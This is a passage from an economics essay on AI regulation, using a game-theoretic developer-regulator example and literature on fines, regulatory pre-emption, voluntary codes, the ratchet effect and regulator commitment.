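OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 and has grown since. Suppose a company of that size could release a model a week early by skipping a test it had promised to run, and that this raised its revenue for the week by 1%. It would take in an extra $3.8 million, nearly four times the largest fine for a first violation, so the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

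The laws don't define what counts as a single violation, so the total fine could be higher if a court counted each skipped test or each model separately. A lawsuit would also bring legal bills and bad publicity. For the largest developers, these laws probably work mainly through reputation, because an official finding that a company broke its word could matter much more to customers and investors than the fine.

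### Europe's larger penalties

The European Union can fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 101*). The 3% figure is the higher one once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's largest fine for a first violation.

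The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules on purpose or through negligence, gives it misleading information, refuses it access to a model for testing, or fails to carry out a measure it has requested. It has had this power since August 2026, and no fine appears to be on public record as of early October. Before imposing a fine, it must present its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 11* that only the Commission can enforce these rules, so Europe also relies on a single enforcer.

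Breaking a published pledge is not among the grounds for a fine. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, and a company that signs it and then ignores it can be penalized only if it has also broken the Act. The Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but the article doesn't specify whether having made them should raise or lower it. So the American laws impose small fines for breaking whatever a developer has written, while the European law imposes large fines for breaching duties that the developer didn't write.

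The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a stronger tool than a fine, because losing access to the European market could cost a developer far more than 3% of its turnover. Rost rates the US medical device regulator as strong on accountability partly because it has similar powers over the products it approves.

Another part of the Act, *Article 93*, comes closer than any of these laws to the bargains in the running example. If the European Commission is discussing a serious risk with a company, the company can offer to take certain precautions. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This lets the developer make its pledge believable and get lighter intervention in return. The developer can't later rewrite the commitments by itself, as it can with a framework in California.

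As in the running example, the bargain's weak point is how firmly it binds the regulator, here the Commission. EU competition law, which has a similar procedure, lists the circumstances in which the Commission may reopen a case. Article 93 has no such list, so a developer that makes an offer has to judge for itself how long the Commission will stand by "no further grounds for action".

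## Voluntary safety measures that forestall regulation

In the running example, the regulator always intervenes unless the developer removes all 10 units of risk or the two strike a bargain. It does so because the first small piece of intervention takes almost no effort. Real rules take a lot of effort to start, because somebody has to study the problem, organize a campaign and win votes before the first rule takes effect. If the developer does enough on its own, the people who want rules may decide that reducing the remaining risk isn't worth that effort. Economists call this pre-emption, meaning voluntary action by firms that leads government to regulate less or not at all.

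### Making a law less worth fighting for

The best-known model of pre-emption, from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), is about factories that pollute. It has three stages. First, the firms in an industry choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, consumers see these cuts and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they pay a fixed cost to inform and organize themselves, and both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines how much more the firms must cut. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

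When firms cut air pollution voluntarily, consumers gain less from a further cut, so they lobby less for one. Firms lobby harder against it, because they have already made the cheap cuts and the next ones are expensive. The cut that regulators require therefore shrinks, but normally by less than the firms' voluntary cut, so the total cut still rises.

In this model, each voluntary cut in pollution raises the value to consumers of staying out of politics by more than the value of entering, until they no longer think a campaign is worth its cost. The cuts make consumers better off even if they do enter politics, whereas a company that wants to keep a rival out of its market usually makes entry unattractive, for instance by preparing for a price war. Polluters can keep consumers out this way because, unlike a rival that stays out of a market, consumers who stay out of politics still benefit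 from the cleaner air.

How much the firms have to cut depends on what it costs consumers to organize. If organizing is very expensive, consumers stay out anyway and the firms do nothing. As organizing gets cheaper, the firms have to cut more to keep consumers out. If it gets too cheap, pre-empting regulation may cost the firms more than fighting over the rules, and they stop trying to pre-empt it.

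### Adding a cost of acting to the running example

Suppose that making any rules at all costs the regulator an extra amount, F. This includes the cost of campaigning for the rules, so the regulator now stands for everyone who wants them. If it acts, it removes half the remaining risk as before, and its loss is ¼(10 − s)² + F. If it doesn't act, its loss is ½(10 − s)². It therefore acts only if:

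¼(10 − s)² > F

If F is 9, an effort of 4 is just enough to forestall the rules. This is the same effort as in the leader outcome, but the developer now faces no intervention and its loss falls from 12 to 0. The table shows what the developer would choose at other values of F, assuming that the regulator sees the developer's effort and that the developer can't reduce it later. The regulator's losses include F whenever it acts.

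| Cost of acting (F) | Effort (s) | Intervention (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Regulator's loss if effort had stayed at 2 | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.17 | 0 | 11.37 | 4 | 18 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 3 |

When F is 1, the developer would need an effort of 8 to forestall the rules, which would give it a loss of 16. It prefers the leader outcome, where its loss is 12. The developer switches to the leader outcome when F falls below about 1.8, and its effort then drops from about 7.3 to 4.

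So a regulator can be worse off when acting becomes easier. Its loss rises from 4 to 10 when F falls from 2 to 1. Maxwell and colleagues draw the same lesson for American states that pay for consumer representation when utilities ask to change their prices. Such a subsidy can help consumers who had no prospect of being heard, because firms start to take them seriously. But if it makes political action too easy, firms may abandon voluntary restraint, and both sides then spend resources on a fight they could have avoided.

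### Why both sides can gain

Firms forestall regulation only when doing so is profitable. It is less obvious that consumers gain, because they might have won stricter rules by lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues show that consumers gain too. Consumers who lobby do better if firms have already made some cuts, because the total cut is larger and they spend less on lobbying. If consumers choose not to lobby after those cuts, they must find that at least as good as lobbying. Consumers are therefore better off than if they had lobbied and the firms had done nothing.

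The first step requires that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Otherwise, voluntary cuts might weaken consumers politically, and consumers might decide not to lobby because they expected to lose.

The comparison is also only with what would have happened without voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues find that the political contest alone produces less pollution control than is best for society, partly because each consumer leaves the lobbying to others. Voluntary cuts can move pollution control closer to the best level or further from it.

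In the running example, the developer and the regulator can both gain while the public faces more risk. When F is 9, pre-emption leaves a risk of 6. If the developer had kept its effort at 2, the regulator would have acted and reduced the risk to 4. The regulator still prefers pre-emption because it avoids the cost of acting. People who would be hurt in an accident but would never have paid for the campaign may disagree. The pollution model has no such people because its consumers are identical, so everyone who suffers from the pollution also shares the cost of fighting it.

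### Evidence from toxic chemicals

A 1986 law required American manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, many of them otherwise unregulated. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of the chemicals that no rule limited at the time. Releases of these 17 fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

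The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by counting members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per 1,000 residents. Members care about pollution and are already organized, so they should be able to campaign more easily. But pollution might affect membership, for example if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states. The researchers therefore used the membership predicted from other facts about a state, such as its residents' education and how they voted, instead of the actual count.

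One extra member per 1,000 residents was associated with a drop of 0.018 in the ratio of releases to the value of goods shipped, about 5% of the average ratio of 0.357. This effect is modest, since one extra member would be a large increase for the average state, which had only 2.2 per 1,000 residents. Each additional year was associated with a drop of 0.033, nearly twice as much.

Maxwell and colleagues suspect that publishing the figures caused part of this yearly fall, because campaigners no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting. They had no figures from before 1987, so they couldn't test this. They cite other researchers' findings that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures first came out, and that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry. But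 those companies may have been more afraid of investors than of lawmakers. States with well-educated residents may also have had cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to the threat of regulation.

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut pollution from 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, with no penalty for refusing or for missing the targets. Releases of the 17 fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals in the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have taken the programme as a sign that federal rules could follow.

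The EPA didn't offer lighter treatment in return. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its statement that participation was "enforcement neutral", so joining brought no relief from normal enforcement. They contrast this with Performance Track, a later EPA programme that openly rewarded members with less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

The state figures support the theory's claim that firms pollute less when regulation is more likely, but they don't show its other claim, that polluting less kept any law from passing.

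### Agreements made under a threat

Sometimes a regulator negotiates with a firm instead of waiting to see what it does. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model a firm that can agree to cut its pollution, knowing that the legislature may impose a law if there is no agreement. With a single firm, they find that there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to cut more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

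We can see why in the running example if we leave out the cost of acting, F. Suppose that without an agreement, the developer makes its usual effort of 2. With probability p, the regulator gets the power to act and sets r = 4; otherwise there are no rules. The developer's average loss is then 16p − 2 and the regulator's is 32 − 16p. Under an agreement, the developer makes a higher effort and the regulator sets no rules. The developer will accept any effort up to 2 + √(32p), and the regulator will accept any effort of at least 10 − √(64 − 32p).

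| Chance of a law (p) | Least effort the regulator accepts | Most effort the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| 25% | 2.52 | 4.83 |
| 50% | 3.07 | 6.00 |
| 100% | 4.34 | 7.66 |

A developer that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer the least safety effort the regulator will accept, while a regulator that can make one will demand the most the developer will accept. Who makes the offer can therefore matter more than how likely a law is. A regulator that makes the offer gets more effort with a 25% chance of a law than it would with a certain law if the developer made the offer.

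The sum of the two losses is lowest when effort is 6 and there is no intervention. The parties can agree on this only if a law is at least 50% likely, and they won't agree on it if the developer dictates the terms. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) ask whether such agreements are good or bad news for environmental protection. In the running example, even the weakest agreement leaves the regulator no worse off on average, but the risk may be higher than the average without an agreement. At p = 50%, the developer's best offer leaves a risk of 6.93, compared with an average of 6 without an agreement.

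Lobbying can also affect how likely or strict the law is. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models a legislature under pressure from a green lobby and a polluters' lobby, and finds that an agreement always emerges and is better for society than the law would have been. Glachant (2004) considers agreements that aren't legally binding, with a polluter that lobbies against the law. These agreements never achieve the best outcome for society, and they are better than the law only in some cases.

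Observers of real programmes also stress the threat of regulation. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when that threat is strong. A research brief, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, reports that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments did little.

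### What voters, activists and officials want

The pollution figures leave half of the theory untested, but experiments can test it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to measure how voluntary environmental programmes by firms affected demand for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, report that the experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

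Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is surprising for activists and officials, who presumably know more than the average voter about what such programmes achieve. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which gives each company a reason to care whether its rivals join, even if it is tempted to leave the work to them. The effect may be stronger in this case because people want a law partly to deal with companies that won't act voluntarily.

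Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), says firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, consumers see for themselves how much firms have cut pollution and work out what a law would add. Participants in the experiments may have done something similar, or they may have overestimated the programmes. Demand for regulation would fall in either case, so the fall alone can't show whether the programmes were good enough to replace a law. The experiments also measured public support for regulation, and a legislature might still pass a law that had lost some support.

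### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of a voluntary code that a whole trade association adopted but didn't enforce. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

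Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

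King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members didn't improve faster than other companies after the programme began, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. That gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

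The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also allow that members may have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier, and that the programme may have improved things the study didn't measure, such as planning for emergencies.

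Responsible Care was like a pledge in the running example with an expected penalty close to zero, which can't make a developer put in more effort than it would anyway. Dirty companies had the most to gain from joining, since membership made them harder to tell apart from clean ones. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

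King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that another researcher had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings about a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator's backing may not fully explain the institute's success.

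### Two ways the public can lose

The argument that both sides gain depends on the public knowing how much the firms have done. Suppose that F is 9 and the public overrates a developer's new safety programme by one unit of effort. The developer can then forestall the rules with a real effort of 3. The regulator's true loss is 24.5, barely below the 25 it would have had with no programme. If the public overrates the programme by two units, the developer can forestall the rules by presenting its usual effort of 2 as a new programme. The regulator's true loss is then 32, so it would have done better to ignore the programme and impose the rules.

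This deception lowers the developer's loss only from 0 to −2 but raises the regulator's by 14. The regulator would therefore have good reason to measure the effort if doing so added less than 14 to its loss. Dana and Nadler similarly note that when voluntary action crowds out regulation, its benefits depend on the initiative being genuine and may be smaller than those of government rules.

The public can also lose if the developer abandons the measure. Suppose the developer makes an effort of 4, the regulator stays out, and a year later the developer considers dropping back to 2. If acting would still add only 9 to the regulator's loss, the regulator would respond to the drop, because acting would lower its other losses by 16. The developer's loss would then rise to 14, so it keeps its effort at 4. But political attention doesn't last, and if the sponsors of a bill lose their seats or the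 public moves on to another problem, acting may add more than 16 to the regulator's loss. The developer can then drop to 2 without any response, which leaves the regulator with a loss of 32.

Even a genuine and permanent measure can cause delays that harm the public. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a firm, a group of activists and a regulator over a long period. The firm restrains itself to forestall regulation, while the activists run boycotts to make regulation more likely. In the published version, the possibility of voluntary restraint saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The running example does not model time, so it leaves out these delays.

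### When visible conduct is enough

Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse their voluntary cuts, and say in a note that the cuts would otherwise have no strategic effect. Their examples are a cleaner process built into a factory (which needs no pledge once installed), a contract that gives an environmental group control over how a company logs its land, and advertising that permanently ties a company's image to its restraint.

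A developer that relies on safety work it could later stop needs either a pledge or a lasting threat of regulation. If the regulator expects the threat to fade, it will expect the developer to drop to 2 and will act while it can. When the regulator's cost of acting, F, is 9, the developer then loses 14. A binding pledge of 4 would cut that loss to 0. The pledge therefore gains the developer 14, compared with 2 when acting has no cost. The expected penalty needed to enforce the pledge is the same in both cases.

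But a weak pledge helps the developer much less here. An expected penalty of 0.5, which earlier gave the developer three-quarters of its possible gain, still holds it at an effort of 3. That effort doesn't forestall the rules when F is 9, because acting lowers the regulator's other losses by 12.25, which is more than F. The developer faces r = 3.5 and a loss of 12.5, a gain of only 1.5 out of a possible 14.

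Negotiated agreements depend more heavily on enforcement, because the developer may do the agreed work long after the legislature has dropped its bill. Suppose the developer agreed to an effort of 6 when a law was 50% likely. If the chance of a law then falls to 10%, the most effort it would keep up voluntarily is 3.79. Keeping its effort at 6 would require a penalty for falling short, or the legislature could pass the law in advance and suspend it while the developer complied with the agreement.

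The regulator's side of the bargain is easier to enforce here than under the conditional promise, because the regulator chooses not to act when acting isn't worth the cost. Maxwell and colleagues make the same point about consumers, whose organizing costs implicitly commit them to accept a certain level of voluntary restraint. The developer can rely on this only while the cost stays high. If an accident or a scandal suddenly lowers the cost of a campaign, the regulator may act even though the developer has already made the effort.

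## Regulators that tighten rules when developers do more

More effort by the developer has so far brought lighter rules or none, but it can also lead a regulator to impose stricter ones. Officials may hesitate to require a test that nobody has managed to run, because a rule that companies can't obey could keep useful products off the market. Once a developer has run the test, officials know it is feasible and can require it.

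### Effort that brings stricter rules

To put this into the running example, suppose each unit of intervention adds a further 4 − 1.5s to the regulator's loss. This is the harm it expects from demanding something infeasible, and it shrinks as the developer's work shows what is possible. (The formula makes sense only for efforts up to about 2.7, after which this harm would be negative.) The regulator adds intervention until the gain and the cost are equal:

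10 − s − r = r + 4 − 1.5s, so r = 3 + s/4

Each unit of effort now raises intervention by a quarter of a unit. A developer that ignores this reply makes an effort of 2, as before, and faces r = 3.5. If it takes the reply into account, its loss is:

½s² − 2s + 4 × (3 + s/4) = ½s² − s + 12

This is lowest at s = 1.

| | Effort (s) | Intervention (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Risk left over |
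|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ignores the reply | 2 | 3.5 | 12 | 19.75 | 4.5 |
| Developer leads | 1 | 3.25 | 11.5 | 29.94 | 5.75 |

The developer gains half a unit by doing less, while the regulator's loss rises by more than 10.

A binding pledge doesn't improve on this, because the developer's best pledge is also s = 1. The pledge would have to cap effort, since a minimum of 1 would let the developer go back up to 2 once the regulator had set its rules.

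The useful commitment here is the regulator's. If it binds itself to r = 3.5 whatever the developer does, effort no longer affects the rules, so the developer goes back to an effort of 2 and the regulator's loss falls from 29.94 to 19.75. The commitment should also be easy to keep, since 3.5 is the regulator's best reply to an effort of 2. The regulator only has to be willing to refuse lighter rules to a developer that cuts its effort to 1, and refusing would add 0.06 to its loss.

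### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect, in which good performance leads to stricter demands later and so discourages good performance. They first noticed it in Soviet planning. Bhaskar describes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* how a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher target for later years, so its manager had less reason to try. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and modelled a firm that weighs its current reward against a harder target later.

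In Weitzman's model, the firm knows in advance how its targets will respond to its output. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners seldom commit to a method of revising targets. In their model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, and the planner tries to infer this from its output. A highly productive firm earns more when the planner thinks its productivity is probably low, so it may produce less to hide its productivity. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its productivity, but may have to offer a first-year scheme that would be wasteful if there were no second year.

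In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended this to a regulator and a firm with many possible levels of efficiency. The regulator sees the firm's costs but can't tell whether low costs come from natural efficiency or hard work. They proved that no first-year scheme can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

For example, suppose each unit of effort cuts a firm's costs by 1, the regulator pays the firm 1 for each unit cut, and an effort of e is a burden of ½e² to the firm. The firm does best with an effort of 1. If it eases off to 0.9, it loses 0.1 in payment and saves 0.095 in effort, a net loss of only 0.005 this year. But the regulator now mistakes it for a firm whose costs are naturally 0.1 higher. Next year the regulator sets a target that such a firm could just meet with an effort of 1, and pays 0.5 to cover that effort. The real firm meets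 the target with an effort of 0.9, which is a burden of 0.405, so it keeps 0.095, whereas it would have kept nothing if it had shown its true efficiency in the first year.

A larger reward for low costs in the first year could lead a less efficient firm to work extremely hard for that year, collect the reward, and quit before the regulator held it to the same standard again.

When the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, Laffont and Tirole find that the best simple scheme is a single cost target for every type of firm. Efficient firms can meet the target with little effort, while inefficient ones must work hard. In one version of the model, average effort in the first year is no lower than it would be if the regulator could commit itself, but too much of it comes from the inefficient firms. Similarly, one compulsory list of safety tests might be easy for the most capable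 developer and very hard for a weaker one, and the regulator would never learn what the capable developer could have done.

Laffont and Tirole show that the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator can commit not to use what it learns in the first year. It then offers the same scheme in both years. They assume it can't make this commitment, partly because one administration can't bind the next.

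Experiments suggest that people respond to this incentive. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market, but these nearly vanished when they introduced competition. Competition helps a productive worker whose employer raises the requirements, because the worker can go elsewhere. A developer cannot leave a regulator as easily, unless it can move its work or its sales to another country.

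### Hiding good work

A developer that fears stricter rules may be able to do the safety work and conceal it. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, make a similar argument about environmental protection. A company that does a lot voluntarily may reveal that protecting the environment is cheap for it, and a regulator with discretion can then demand more. The company may therefore prefer to hide how much it does.

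In the running example, a developer that makes an effort of 2 but shows the regulator only 1 faces r = 3.25 and has a loss of 11, compared with 11.5 if it actually cuts its effort to 1. The public is also better off than if the developer cuts its effort, because the remaining risk is 4.75 instead of 5.75. But hiding effort works only if the regulator believes it is seeing all of the developer's effort. The regulator and other developers also can't learn from hidden work which safety measures are feasible.

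A regulator needs to know how developers expect it to respond before it can interpret their safety reports. Developers that expect lighter rules in return for more safety work have a reason to exaggerate how much they do. If they expect stricter rules, a developer that reports little safety work may be doing more than it admits.

### Plans that their makers later abandon

The regulator in the running example would gain by promising in March not to respond to the developer's effort. But by June the developer has already chosen its effort, and the regulator picks its best reply. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this problem is general. They call a policy consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose the same way later. Choosing policy this way ignores how people's expectations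 of the policy affected their earlier actions, so it can turn out worse than following a fixed rule.

Kydland and Prescott use patents as an example. Once an inventor has created a product, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but a government that did this would get fewer inventions. They also discuss proposals to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Such a tax wouldn't affect past decisions, as its supporters correctly argued, but companies that expect such taxes will invest less in finding new oil. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers know the effects of their actions and want what is best for society, and they stress that the reason for limiting policymakers' discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil."

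The same weakness can make a regulator too generous. To discourage building on a flood plain, a government may announce that it won't protect houses there. But once the houses are built, it will want to build dams to protect them, and people who expect this build anyway. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, describe a similar problem in disaster relief, where the public learns to ignore policymakers' statements and watch their actions.

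A government could face this problem with an AI developer it considers too important to lose. Suppose the developer's benefit of 2 from each unit of effort comes entirely from avoiding accident losses. If it expects the government to cover half of those losses, its benefit falls to 1, and a developer that does not account for the regulator's response when choosing its effort cuts that effort from 2 to 1. The original regulator, which removes half of the remaining risk, then raises its intervention from 4 to 4.5, and its loss rises from 16 to 20.25, excluding the cost of the rescue. A promise never to rescue the developer would prevent this if the developer believed it.

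A government's promise to limit a rescue may be more believable than a promise to refuse one. Buol and Vaughan give the example of a rule that caps flood relief at 10% of the value of the damaged property. If the developer expected the government to cover only 10% of its accident losses, its effort would be 1.8.

### A speed limit that needs no promise

Regulators would need less commitment if they could find a policy they would still want to carry out later. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes such a policy for a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or dangerous. In the model, a firm chooses at each date how far to scale the technology up, and can never scale it back down. The firm and the regulator learn about the danger from wider use and from waiting. Wider use is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits.

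The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also keener to go ahead than society would be, because it doesn't bear all the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned and may not know how keen it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a robust policy, one whose worst result for society is the least bad across every way the firm might be learning and every degree of keenness the model allows. They prove that an adaptive speed limit is robust in this sense. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in control and had only its own information. It then forbids the firm to go further, and neither taxes nor subsidizes it below that limit. The limit changes as the regulator learns more.

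Suppose, for instance, that a single step would gain society 10 if the technology is good and lose it 10 if the technology is bad. The firm would also gain 10 but would lose only 5. The step is worth taking for society if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, and for the firm if that chance is above one third. The regulator puts the chance at 60%, so it expects society to gain 2 on average and allows the step.

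The firm may know more than this. If its private tests will put the chance at 20% with probability one-third and at 80% with probability two-thirds, it stops when the result is 20%, and society's average gain rises to 4. If the tests will instead put the chance at 40% or 80% with equal probability, the firm goes ahead either way. Society would prefer it to stop at 40%, but the average gain is still 2. The firm's private knowledge never lowers society's average gain and can raise it, because any news bad enough to stop a firm that is too keen would also make society want to stop.

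The regulator can't guarantee more than 2, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no policy could beat what the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology itself. The full proof uses the same comparison, but also has to cover many dates and a firm that goes slowly because it is waiting for news.

The regulator does not need to commit in advance, because the limit at each date is the one it would choose at that date anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply a strict test of time consistency. The regulator must have no alternative that is at least as good against every possible firm and better against some, after any sequence of events, including ones that the policy should have prevented. They prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that passes.

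Other policies can be robust without passing this test. A regulator might combine the same limit with payments that encourage the firm to scale up to it. It would later want to cancel the payments, because a firm with bad news would be more likely to stop early without them. Koh and Sanguanmoo had already found in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that a fixed tax, together with a cap that adapts as the regulator learns, is robust. That paper considered only learning from use.

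The speed limit also gives the firm no reason to hold back today in the hope of a looser limit tomorrow, because the limit doesn't depend on how the firm reached its current level. But this assumes that the firm can't choose how much the regulator learns, which may not be true for AI. In the model, the regulator's knowledge depends only on the scale of the technology, the date and chance. If regulators learn about AI mainly from developers' own tests, a developer that fears a lower limit has a reason to test less, and the ratchet effect returns.

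The model also has only one firm and assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled the technology and stop it at the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their result covers how fast a developer may scale the technology, but not how a regulator could encourage safety effort along the way.

### How a regulator can bind itself

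A **safe harbour** is a promise that anyone who meets certain conditions won't face further demands. American landowners used to have a reason not to restore wildlife habitat, because endangered animals might move in and trigger new restrictions on using the land. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Safe Harbor Agreements*, owners who help a species recover receive formal assurances that the Service won't ask more of them as long as they fulfil the agreement.

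A safe harbour can also reward effort. Suppose the regulator in the running example promises r = 3.25 to a developer that makes an effort of at least 2.5, and r = 3.5 otherwise. The developer accepts, which lowers its loss from 12 to 11.13 and the regulator's from 19.75 to 15.13. Once the developer has done the work, the regulator would do best to set r = 3.63. Breaking the promise in this way would lower the regulator's loss by only 0.14 but raise the developer's to 12.63, more than if it had never accepted. The developer therefore needs a promise it can enforce, even though the regulator has little to gain by breaking it.

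**Fixed review dates** let a company keep the benefit of good performance for a while. Laffont and Tirole give the example of electric utilities, which can profit from cutting their costs until the regulator next revises their terms. Suppose the rules stay at r = 3.5 for the first half of the period the developer cares about and then follow r = 3 + s/4. If the developer keeps its effort constant, an extra unit of effort adds 0.5 to the regulatory burden instead of 1, so it chooses an effort of 1.5. But the regulator should look at the whole period when it reviews the rules, or the developer will cut its effort just before the review.

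Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For economic policy, they say Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years. They also want the rules to be simple, so everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them.

**Statutory standards** take the decision away from the regulator. Buol and Vaughan discuss supervisors who say they will close any bank whose capital falls too low, but then keep a failing bank open to avoid the cost of closing it. Bankers who expect this let their capital run down. A 1991 law requires American supervisors to take specified steps when a bank's capital falls below certain thresholds. A legislature can still change such a law, but it has to do so openly and win a vote.

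### The price of giving up flexibility

A regulator that binds itself may later learn that it chose the wrong rule. For example, it might fix r = 3.5 when it believes the risk is 10, then discover that the risk is higher. The table compares its loss under three policies. A regulator that is free to respond to everything gets an effort of only 1 from the developer, compared with 2 under the other two policies.

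| Actual risk | Fixed at r = 3.5 | Free to respond to everything | Bound only not to respond to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.75 | 29.94 | 19.75 |
| 16 | 64.75 | 73.44 | 55.75 |
| 20 | 114.75 | 112.44 | 89.75 |

The fixed rule is still better than full discretion when the risk is 16, even though the regulator would by then prefer r = 6.5. But discretion is better when the risk is twice what the regulator thought. This could easily happen with AI, where a two-year delay can span several generations of models. Buol and Vaughan likewise argue that discretion is more valuable when the environment is uncertain, provided people believe what policymakers announce.

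The results in the last column are at least as good as those in the others at every level of risk. The regulator in that column promises not to raise its demands in response to a developer doing more, but keeps the right to respond to anything else it learns about the danger. One way to write such a promise could be a safe harbour with an exception for new evidence of serious harm.

The two kinds of information may be hard to separate. If a developer runs an unusually thorough test and discovers a dangerous ability, the regulator learns both that the test is feasible and that the danger is real. It could respond to the danger by restricting every model that has the ability, and agree not to make the test compulsory until a fixed review date. But the developer's own test would still have led to the restriction, so developers would still have some reason to test less.

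## Several developers facing one regulator

Regulators usually write one set of rules for a whole industry. Each developer then bears the full burden of its own safety effort, but its rivals share the reward of lighter rules. As a result, a pledge can matter even when the regulator sees every developer's effort before setting the rules.

Suppose there are n developers with the same losses as before, and the regulator responds to their average effort:

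r = (10 − average s)/2

With two developers, an extra unit of effort by either one raises the average by half a unit and lowers intervention by a quarter of a unit. This saves the developer 1, whereas a lone developer would have saved 2. In general the saving is 2/n. Each developer adds this to its direct benefit of 2 and chooses:

s = 2 + 2/n

| Developers | Effort of each (s) | Intervention (r) | Each developer's loss | Regulator's loss | Gain to each if all do 4 instead | Gain from then breaking ranks |
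|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 12.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 13.28 | 14.44 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Very many | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

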